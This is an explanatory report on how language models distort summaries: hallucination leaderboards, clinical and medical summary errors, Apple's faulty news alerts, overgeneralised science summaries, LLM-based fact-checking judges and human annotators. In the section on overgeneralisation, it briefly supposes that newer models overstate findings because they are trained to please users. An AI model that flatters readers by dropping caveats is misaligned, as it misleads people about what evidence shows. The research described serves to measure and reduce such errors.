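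They did not comment on a subtler error in a summary of the same article. William Barr, a former attorney general, had questioned what Trump was doing with the documents. The article's next sentence says "there has been speculation" that Trump wanted them as keepsakes or for a business deal, without naming anyone who speculated. GPT-3's summary attributes the "speculating" to Barr. The model joined the two sentences and gave the second one the subject of the first.

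### Error rates on longer and harder texts

The near-perfect ratings of 2023 were for summaries of short news articles. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has run a public leaderboard of language models since 2023. In November 2025 it replaced the original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 texts from fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are difficult texts, such as a passage from a technical manual on how a processor starts up. The longest texts are 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

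Each model receives a text with instructions to summarise it using only the information given, to infer nothing and to stay under 20% of the original length. Vectara's own scoring model, HHEM, then scores the summary from 0 to 1. The published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals do not count as errors, so Vectara also publishes how often each model answers. Its ranking of the best 25 models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time.

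*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a second Vectara leaderboard that uses a different scorer, FaithJudge. FaithJudge is a language model that is given examples of human-labelled hallucinations before it evaluates a new output. The second set of rates below comes from the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025).

| Model | Hallucination rate | Scorer |
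|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | HHEM, November 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 | Above 10% | HHEM, November 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | HHEM, November 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% | FaithJudge, 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | FaithJudge, 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% | FaithJudge, 2025 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 15.9% | FaithJudge, 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% | FaithJudge, 2025 |

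All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 3 Pro was the newest model on the HHEM leaderboard and one of the most capable, but its hallucination rate was four times that of the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With 7,700 texts, chance can explain a difference of only about one percentage point between two models. Systematic errors by HHEM are a bigger concern, because a larger sample does not remove them. For example, if HHEM tends to mark correct inferences as errors, models whose summaries contain more of them will score worse. Such summaries would break the prompt's rule against inference but would not necessarily mislead readers.

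The rate also counts a summary with one small unsupported detail the same as one that is wrong throughout. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries but does not adjust the rates for it, although longer summaries have more room for errors. Rates were higher for difficult texts and generally higher for longer ones. This is one reason the new rates far exceeded those on the original leaderboard, and the increase does not mean that models had become worse.

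The FaithJudge rates cover summarisation and two other tasks, answering questions and describing structured data, in which the model must also rely on documents it receives. Answers drawn from many web pages, such as Google's AI Overviews, differ even more from a summary of one text. A search system first has to choose the pages, which may contradict one another or be out of date. The answer can be faithful to an inaccurate page, or combine two accurate pages into a false statement, so the system's error rate measures a different mixture of failures.

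### Negation errors in clinical notes

Reversals are especially dangerous in medical notes because many findings are negative. A doctor may record that a patient has no fever and no drug allergies, and a summary that omits the "no" means the opposite. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted negation errors as a separate category. They ran 18 experiments, each with a different prompt or procedure, in which a language model wrote notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

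Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something that the transcript did not support. The doctors classed 82 as fabrications, 56 as negation errors, 33 as errors of context and 20 as errors about causes. They considered 84 of the 191 major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it.

The rate sounds low because it is per sentence, and the average note had 29 sentences. On average, there was one negation error for every eight notes and one major error of any kind for every five or six. A negation error need not reverse something the patient said. A note that records "no fever" when nobody mentioned fever adds a negative finding, which may be true or false. The 56 negation errors are therefore an upper estimate of how often the model turned a positive statement into a negative one or the reverse.

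The overall rate also averages good and bad procedures. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of short facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. The 25 notes written this way contained 25 major and 29 minor hallucinations, 28% of the total from all 18 experiments. A more ordinary prompt had produced four major and five minor hallucinations. Short facts may lose the context that shows who said what and why, although Asgari and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

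The ordinary prompt told the model that "every decision you take is life or death" and that it must be completely accurate. The best results came from a later prompt that dropped that sentence and gave precise instructions. It specified what each part of the note should contain, asked for all important negative findings, and told the model to write "unknown" where a condition's status was missing. Major hallucinations fell from four to one, and major omissions from 24 to 10. The fall in hallucinations could easily be due to chance, but the fall in omissions is more convincing. Several parts of the prompt changed at once, so the comparison does not show which of them helped.

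Asgari and colleagues worked at the London company Tortus AI and were testing its procedure for writing notes. They had a commercial interest in low error rates, but they also published the experiments that went badly.

Older models seem to have done considerably worse. Asgari's team cites an earlier study of the same collection of consultations, in which notes by BART models averaged 3.9 errors and 6.6 omissions. The team's own figures come to 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones per note. The two studies defined errors differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. For notes written by people, Asgari's team cites an estimate of at least one error and four omissions.

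Smaller models can still have high error rates on specialised text. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* covers reports on mechanical thrombectomy, an operation to remove a blood clot from a stroke patient's artery. Four of the models had hallucination rates of 23–25%. About 45% of the hallucinations were about whether the blood vessel was on the left or right, and 31% were about which vessel the operation had reopened. In one case, a model classed a successful operation as unsuccessful.

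The researchers suggest that the reports repeat "left", "right" and similar vessel names so often that the models combine them incorrectly. This resembles the binding errors of the first headline generators. Confusing left and right changes only one word, so the sentence stays just as fluent.

### News alerts on the iPhone

Apple's phones produced the best-known reversals of meaning by a summariser in everyday use. In autumn 2024 the company introduced a feature that combined several notifications from one app into a short summary. In December the BBC complained that a summary of its news alerts contained the claim "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione was under arrest for the killing of Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, and had not shot himself. The summary kept the accused gunman and the verb but made him the victim as well. It appeared under the BBC's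 name, so readers had little reason to doubt that the BBC had written it.

Other cases were closer to meaning drift. A summary of alerts from the *New York Times* read "Netanyahu arrested", but the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. In January 2025, before the darts player Luke Littler had played in the world championship final, a summary of BBC alerts stated that he had won the title. Another stated that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, but the story was about a Brazilian player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva. Later that month, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

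News alerts may be hard to summarise despite being short, because they are already summaries with few words to spare. A model that shortens "arrest warrant" to "arrested" turns a court's decision into an arrest that did not happen. Apple's system also has to combine alerts on unrelated stories into one summary. Apple did not publish how often the summaries were wrong, so these cases show the kinds of mistake but not their frequency.

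### Findings that become too broad

A summary of research can preserve who did what and still drift in meaning by claiming too much. Suppose a paper reports that a drug "reduced pain in 62% of the patients in this trial". The summary "the drug reduces pain" omits the patients and the percentage, and its present tense turns a result into a general rule. If the summary also recommends the drug, it turns a description into advice.

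*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Summaries counted as overgeneralisations if their conclusions were broader than those of the originals. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Claude produced the most accurate summaries, according to Gaskell (2025).

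The researchers also found that the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Press reports said that chatbots were five times more likely to overgeneralise, which treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. The odds are the number of summaries that overgeneralise divided by the number that don't. If 10% of human summaries overgeneralised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply 35% for the models, or three and a half times as many. If 30% did, the models' share would be about 68%, a little more than twice as many.

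Part of the difference between the human and chatbot summaries may reflect the audience. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* points out that the human summaries were written in an expert setting and may not resemble those written for the public. Experts writing for other experts have good reason to keep the details of the sample and the past tense, which a journalist writing for general readers might well drop. The study also focused on medical research and used only a few prompts.

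Models asked to avoid inaccuracies were about twice as likely to overgeneralise as those asked for a simple summary, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*. A request for accuracy does not specify which limits on a finding the model should keep. Similarly, in the experiments on clinical notes, the prompt with specific instructions did better than the one that stressed life and death. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. According to Gaskell, they also suggest prompts that keep to cautious wording in the past tense.

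Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overstate findings more often. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek both did so more than their older versions. A possible explanation is that developers train models to please users, who may prefer a plain general statement to a qualified one, but comparing versions cannot test this. The comparison also does not cover models released after early 2025.

Broad statements are easy to overlook because they often sound like better writing. Peters told Live Science that generalisation "can seem benign, or even helpful" until it becomes clear that the meaning has changed. A reader who has seen only the summary cannot tell that a treatment worked in one group of patients and was not tested in others.

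### Unsupported claims in summaries of clinical trials

In the most recent of these tests, *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from 2026, with two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 200 completed trials of treatments for cancer, mental illness and type 2 diabetes. Each model received the main fields of a trial's entry in a public register, including its results, and wrote three summaries of 150 to 200 words: one for doctors, one for patients and one for the insurers and other bodies that pay for treatment. Williams instructed the models to use only information from the record and to say when data were missing.

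One annotator scored 51 of the resulting 1,800 summaries on six aspects of faithfulness. A score of 3 meant fully faithful, 2 meant a minor problem and 1 meant a clear violation. Four of the averages were:

| Aspect | Average score |
|---|---|
| No unsupported claims | 1.55 |
| Correct numbers and results | 2.29 |
| Balance of good and bad findings | 2.71 |
| Correct use of statistics | 2.73 |

Williams does not give the share of summaries with each score, but the averages set limits on it. The average of 1.55 for unsupported claims means that between 45% and 73% of the summaries had the lowest score. By the same reasoning, between about 36% and 71% had at least a minor problem with numbers or results. Between 15% and 29% had such a problem with balance, so one-sided selection of findings was much less common.

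These figures are far worse than the 0.97 and 0.99 for news in 2023, but much of the gap probably comes from the task. A register entry is a set of technical fields rather than a readable article, and a writer explaining a cancer drug to a patient in 150 words would naturally add what kind of drug it is and how it works. Williams gives a drug's mechanism of action as an example of a claim a model might add. Such additions can be true and useful, like the names and titles added in XSum summaries, but the prompt had forbidden them and the study did not check whether they were true. The study also had only one annotator, so it could not measure agreement between annotators.

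Williams also scored all 1,800 summaries with an entailment model. The average probability it gave that the record supported a sentence was 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These values are a poor measure of unsupported claims, because across the 51 annotated summaries their correlation with human scores for such claims was −0.06. Williams explains that a plausible addition can score well because it does not contradict the record. But a properly working entailment model should classify such an addition as neutral, so the fault seems to lie with this small model rather than with entailment as a test.

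In a second experiment, each prompt also contained ten related abstracts from medical journals, which the models could use only as background. The average entailment score rose by 0.0125. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even this small gain is statistically significant, but it does not show that the models added fewer unsupported claims. The abstracts might even supply new material for such claims. The annotator did not score this second set of summaries.

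Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no clear advantage over GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier. The three models had broadly similar scores across the six aspects and differed most on unsupported claims and one-sided selection. If the 51 summaries were split evenly, each model produced only 17, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

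## How language-model judges and human readers miss errors, 2023–2026

From 2023, researchers increasingly used large language models to check summaries, because a general model can be prompted to compare a summary with its source without special training. The best of these judges are more accurate than the earlier entailment and question-answering checkers, but they still miss some errors and reject some faithful summaries. Their accuracy is also hard to measure, because the human labels used as the correct answers contain mistakes.

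### Judging a whole summary or each claim

The simplest judge receives the source, the summary and a question, such as whether the source supports everything in the summary. It answers yes or no, or gives a score, for example from 1 to 5. Some prompts also require it to give a reason or quote the unsupported words.

Another method splits the summary into short claims, which the judge checks separately. The summary passes only if every claim does. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives an example from an interview about airlines. According to the summary, some airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. This sentence contains four claims: what the airlines argue about weather, what they argue about labour, and the experts' disagreement on each. In the interview, the guest accepts weather as an excuse but not labour problems, so the claim that experts disagree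 about weather is unsupported. A judge that reads the sentence as a whole can easily overlook this error because the other three claims are correct.

Splitting a summary into claims also creates more opportunities for false alarms. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and its errors are independent, the probability that it accepts all ten claims in a faithful summary is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

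Splitting text into claims has made little difference to accuracy. In the MiniCheck experiments, it raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and doubled the cost. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, repeated the comparison with newer models and found changes of less than one point, including a slight drop for GPT-5.2. These tests mostly split single sentences. For whole summaries, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports an average of 73% for GPT-4o when it checked claims separately and 77% when it judged the summary as a whole, although the prompts also differed. Splitting is useful mainly because it shows the user which claim is wrong.

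The wording of the prompt can matter much more. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of prompt on 150 examples, most of them with artificial errors. GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 91% with a short instruction but 66% when the prompt gave it the role of a journalist checking facts before publication. The gap is large, though the figures are imprecise because only 25 of the examples were error-free.

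Laban and colleagues also checked whether the judges' explanations for rejecting summaries were correct. One altered summary referred to the television presenter Mary Berry as "he". GPT-4's explanation identified the pronoun error, while the explanation from Alpaca, a smaller model, incorrectly said that the article did not mention Berry's announcement that she was leaving her show. Annotators read more than 3,600 explanations from 16 models. Only three models (GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Bard) explained the error correctly more than half the time, and nine did so in less than 10% of cases.

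### Small edits to good summaries

Earlier benchmarks required annotators to read a long article and search an unfamiliar summary for errors. To get cheaper and more reliable labels, Laban's team built the SummEdits benchmark around small changes to good summaries.

An annotator first reads a document and its summary, and discards the summary if it contains any flaw. GPT-3.5 then writes many slightly edited versions of each summary that is kept. The same annotator labels each version as consistent, inconsistent or borderline, and the benchmark leaves out the borderline cases. This work is much faster because the annotator already knows the document and needs to judge only the changes. The team produced 6,348 examples in ten fields, including news, US bills and Shakespeare's plays, for about $3,000.

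Some edits keep the meaning, such as replacing "delete" with "remove", while others reverse it. In one summary, European Commission employees must delete TikTok from their work devices, but after the edit they are "not required" to. In another, a method helps when training data is "limited", which the edit changes to "abundant".

| Judge | Balanced accuracy on SummEdits |
|---|---|
| SummaC | 58.8% |
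| QAFactEval | 65.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.3% |
| GPT-4 | 82.4% |
| GPT-4, also shown the original summary | 88.9% |
| Human annotators | 90.9% |

SummaC had scored 97% on the team's artificial examples, which resemble those used to train one of its versions. Here it scores only slightly better than guessing, so its success on one kind of artificial error did not carry over to another.

Laban and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was about eight points behind people. However, the comparison favours the annotators, who had read and approved the original summary and so knew what the edit had changed. With the same information, GPT-4 came within two points of them. Much of the gap may therefore come from the annotators' extra information rather than better reasoning. The study reports no score for people who saw only the document and the edited summary, as an ordinary reader would.

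GPT-4's balanced accuracy in detecting errors was 93% for inserted negations and 87% for invented facts, but 82% for altered names or phrases and 81% for words replaced by their opposites. An inserted "not" is a visible clue, whereas "abundant" fits a sentence as naturally as the "limited" it replaced. The altered names include some swapped roles, as in an edited summary of a Shakespeare scene where an alliance with the Volscians that endangers Rome becomes an alliance with the Romans that endangers the Volscians.

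Judges also did better when a summary contained more kinds of error, with the average across all systems rising from 59% for one kind to 74% for four. A single altered word in an otherwise faithful summary is therefore among the hardest errors to detect, and the reversed headlines of 2015 and 2016 often had little else wrong with them.

### A small checker trained on difficult examples

Running GPT-4 on every sentence of every summary was expensive, so MiniCheck used it to create training examples for a much smaller model. That model had to learn to combine facts from different sentences.

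GPT-3.5 first split a claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only when combined. As an invented example, the fact "The mayor opened the library" could follow from "The mayor cut the ribbon at the new building on Mill Street" and "The new building on Mill Street is the library". GPT-4 turned all these sentences into a document that supports the claim. It also wrote versions with one sentence left out, and the team kept a version as a negative example if the rest no longer supported the fact. A checker that only looks for shared words does badly on such examples because the documents that support the claim and those that don't are nearly identical.

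A second method removed sentences from real documents. Together, the two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the team added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark built to test MiniCheck, combines ten collections of human judgements. It covers summaries of news, dialogues and meetings, as well as answers to questions and claims from Wikipedia. Unlike many earlier tests, it uses one threshold for all the collections.

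| Checker | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | Meetings | Average of ten collections | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 54.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 66.5% | $1.87 |
| SummaC, best match | 51.1% | 61.5% | 71.0% | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| MiniCheck | 69.9% | 74.3% | 77.3% | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 66.7% | 76.5% | 79.9% | 75.3% | $107 |

MiniCheck almost matched GPT-4's accuracy at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. But both were only modestly accurate, especially on the short news summaries that researchers had studied most. GPT-4o, a later model, did hardly better. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that it averaged 75.9% on a version of the benchmark with 11 collections.

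### Summaries on which checkers disagree

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench* from difficult cases. They took summaries by ten language models from Vectara's leaderboard and ran five checkers on them, including Vectara's own HHEM and two GPT models. They kept articles for which the checkers disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed articles with garbled or confusing text, 660 summaries remained.

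Eleven annotators, about half of whom had published research on hallucination, marked every suspicious passage. They labelled a passage "unwanted" if it was clearly unsupported and not harmless, "benign" if it was unsupported but true or reasonable, and "questionable" if people could disagree about whether it was an error.

The checkers scored between 45% and 58% in balanced accuracy, close to guessing. They may do better on ordinary summaries, because the way these summaries were selected almost guarantees low scores. If three of five checkers accept a summary and two reject it, either 60% or 40% of the verdicts are correct, however accurate the checkers are elsewhere. Selection does not fully explain the low scores, since MiniCheck was not used to choose the summaries and still scored no more than 55%. Bao and colleagues warn that the rankings apply only to challenging cases.

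The scores also depend on how researchers treat borderline content. Bao and colleagues counted questionable passages as errors and benign ones as acceptable. Researchers at Vectara and several universities later excluded both groups and tested more judges on an enlarged collection, where the best ordinary judge reached 69%.

The same researchers then developed FaithJudge, which shows the judge model other summaries of the same article that people have already labelled. With nine of these examples in the prompt, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 84%. The examples probably help because different models often make similar mistakes about the same article. The method works only for articles that already have labelled summaries, so it suits a leaderboard with a fixed set of articles but cannot check summaries of new ones.

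### Scores from 2025

Si and colleagues published some of the newest comparisons in December 2025, along with FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter checker that also explains its verdicts. In training, FaithLens received a reward if its explanation helped a weaker model reach the right answer. The tests used LLM-AggreFact and a dataset that requires several steps of reasoning, both with labels that Seo, Han and colleagues corrected in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025). The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

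| Checker | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | Average of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.3 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 70.0 | 72.7 | 80.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.6 | 73.6 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 86.8 | 76.8 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
| FaithLens | 84.9 | 79.0 | 86.4 |

GPT-5.2 averaged ten points more than GPT-4o but scored slightly lower on XSum. Each of the 12 tests has only about 100 examples, so chance could explain a difference of several points on a single test. FaithLens's 0.3-point lead in the average is far too small to show that it is better than GPT-5.2, but FaithLens costs less than a hundredth as much to run. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may be more accurate.

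### When errors are rare

The practical value of an accuracy of about 85% depends on how many summaries are faulty. Suppose a judge detects 80% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 85%. If 50 of 1,000 summaries are faulty, it finds 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 good ones, so only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct.

In general, if p is the share of faulty summaries, s the share of these that the judge catches and f the share of good summaries that it flags, then

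share of flags that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this formula to the same judge with different numbers of errors:

| Faulty summaries in 1,000 | Found | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| 300 | 240 | 60 | 70 | 77% |

The last row resembles the situation in 2019, when Kryściński and colleagues found errors in 30% of summaries. As summarisers improve, the same judge's flags become less reliable. Many benchmarks hide this effect because they contain roughly equal numbers of good and bad examples, or use a measure that gives both groups equal weight.

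The assumed rates are realistic. On FaithBench, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted content (81%) and 27 of 203 consistent ones (13%). At these rates, if 5% of summaries had unwanted content, only 24% of FaithJudge's flags would be correct. FaithBench contains difficult summaries, so the false-alarm rate may be lower on ordinary ones.

False alarms also distort published error rates. The judge in the table flags 10.7% of summaries when 1% are wrong and 13.5% when 5% are. A summariser with five times as many errors as another would therefore look only slightly worse on a leaderboard. Researchers can correct for this if they know s and f. With q as the share of flagged summaries,

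p = (q − f) / (s − f)

For q = 0.135, this gives the true rate of 0.05. But the result is sensitive to small mistakes in f. If the judge actually flags 12% of good summaries and the researchers assume 10%, they calculate an error rate of 7.7% instead of 5%.

Adding a second judge would help if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. Counting only the summaries that both judges flagged would then catch 32 of the 50 errors, with about 10 false alarms, so 77% of the flags would be correct. But real judges tend to fail on the same summaries. In the FaithJudge experiments, a majority vote among four models scored 80%, while the best single model scored 84%.

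A judge with many false alarms can still save work. An editor who checks the 135 flagged summaries by hand finds 40 errors, and only about 1% of the 865 unflagged summaries contain errors, compared with 5% of all the summaries. The judge is much less suitable for deleting or rewriting summaries automatically, because most of the summaries it changed would be good ones.

### How often annotators agree

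Researchers measure a judge's accuracy against human labels, so the labels limit what they can learn. The figures below are values of kappa or of Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure:

| Collection | What the annotators decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| FRANK | Whether a sentence contains an error | 0.58 |
| DialSummEval | How consistent a dialogue summary is, from 1 to 5 | 0.67 |
| FaithBench | Acceptable, questionable or unwanted | 0.58 |
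| FaithBench | Clearly consistent or unwanted only | 0.75 |
| SummEdits | Consistent, inconsistent or borderline | 0.82 |
| SummEdits | Without borderline cases | 0.92 |

The measures and tasks differ, so small differences in agreement mean little. Expertise alone did not produce high agreement. In the first round of FaithBench, annotators worked independently and agreement was as low as 0 in some cases. It rose considerably after they discussed their disagreements, which suggests that they had overlooked some errors as well as interpreted others differently. SummEdits has the highest agreement because its annotators had a much easier task and the benchmark excludes doubtful cases.

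Seo and colleagues looked for faulty labels in 1,749 examples from 14 collections, most of them part of LLM-AggreFact. They used four language models to find examples where a model disagreed with the human label, then ran three further language-model checks to keep only well-argued cases. Two people then reviewed each of the 344 that remained. They judged the label wrong in 117 cases, the model wrong in 68, and the other 159 ambiguous.

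In one ambiguous case, the model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as the same football club. This is correct if "United" means Manchester United, but a reader who doesn't know the nickname could reasonably reject the claim. Even these reviewers agreed on only 52% of the cases at first.

The labels on the news summaries changed most. The number of CNN/Daily Mail examples labelled "unsupported" fell from 47 to 21 after the review. With the corrected labels, MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth among the judges, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Small differences between judges on the older labels are therefore weak evidence that one judge is better than another.

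Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that human raters noticed fewer factual errors in assertive texts. An assertive summary may therefore receive a better rating than a cautious one with the same errors.

### Correcting annotators or swaying them

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can find mistakes in human labels, which could help researchers improve benchmarks. They used two collections of news summaries, QAGS-C (235 examples) and SummEval (1,600 examples). GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each marked the first unsupported passage they found in a summary and gave a reason. When either model disagreed with the original label, two people made a new decision.

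These adjudicators reviewed all 41 disputed summaries in QAGS-C and 100 of the 242 in SummEval, and they often sided with the models. When both models found an error that the original annotators had not, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 43 of 44 cases. When both models accepted a summary that the original annotators had rejected, the adjudicators agreed with the models in only 27 of 40 cases.

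With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 88% to 96%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 86% to 90%. Atasoy and colleagues conclude that the models had detected subtle errors that people had missed. This is plausible, because checking a marked passage against the article is easier than finding an error in the first place. Laban and colleagues had a similar result in 2023 with GPT-4, which rejected 101 summaries labelled consistent in an older benchmark. An annotator found that its explanation was at least partly correct for 80 of them.

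But the procedure may also have influenced the adjudicators. They saw the models' reasons and marked passages before deciding, while the original label came without any explanation. Both adjudicators were members of the research team, and they had no special training or shared definition of hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussion, a vote among the original label, the two models and the two adjudicators decided the final label. When the models agreed, their two votes and one adjudicator's made a majority.

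The study's adjudicators did not review summaries on which the models and the original label agreed, so any mistake they shared remained in the data. For SummEval, the team assumed that the other 142 disputed cases would turn out like the 100 it had reviewed, so the corrected accuracies are partly estimates.

The reviewers in the study by Seo and colleagues also saw the models' reasoning, but accepted it over the original label in only about a third of cases, so people do not always accept a well-argued explanation from a model. These reviewers had to name any debatable points and could classify an example as ambiguous. Those instructions may have made them more critical, but the cases were different too, so the comparison does not show that the instructions had this effect.

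To test whether a model's verdict corrects reviewers or only persuades them, researchers could ask another group to judge the same summaries with the suspicious passage marked but the model's verdict and reason hidden. They could also mark some passages at random. If reviewers rejected many faithful passages just because they were marked, the procedure would be creating errors. Some studies already hide such information. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026), three evaluators compared original and corrected summaries in random order without knowing which was which.

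### What readers remember

Annotators have the source in front of them and know they are looking for errors. Most readers of a summary have neither advantage, and they may not notice how much the summary affects them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, studied this in a randomised experiment with 278 people, using Amazon's AI summaries of product reviews. The summaries changed participants' opinions of the products, and negative ones had a larger effect than positive ones. Participants said they preferred the customers' own reviews, but often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. The experiment did not test whether they could recognise a false summary.

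In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested whether false information can change people's memory of a text they have read. They showed 180 people an article and divided them into five groups. One group did nothing further, two read an AI summary (one honest, one misleading), and two discussed the article with a chatbot (one honest, one misleading). Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article, ten about its actual content and five about the misinformation.

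In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, a misleading summary increased false memories slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. A misleading chatbot had a larger effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had only 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the summary.

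These participants had just read the article and could compare the summary with what they remembered. People who read only a news alert or a chatbot's summary cannot make that comparison, so the weak effect in this experiment is poor evidence of how often they believe a false summary.
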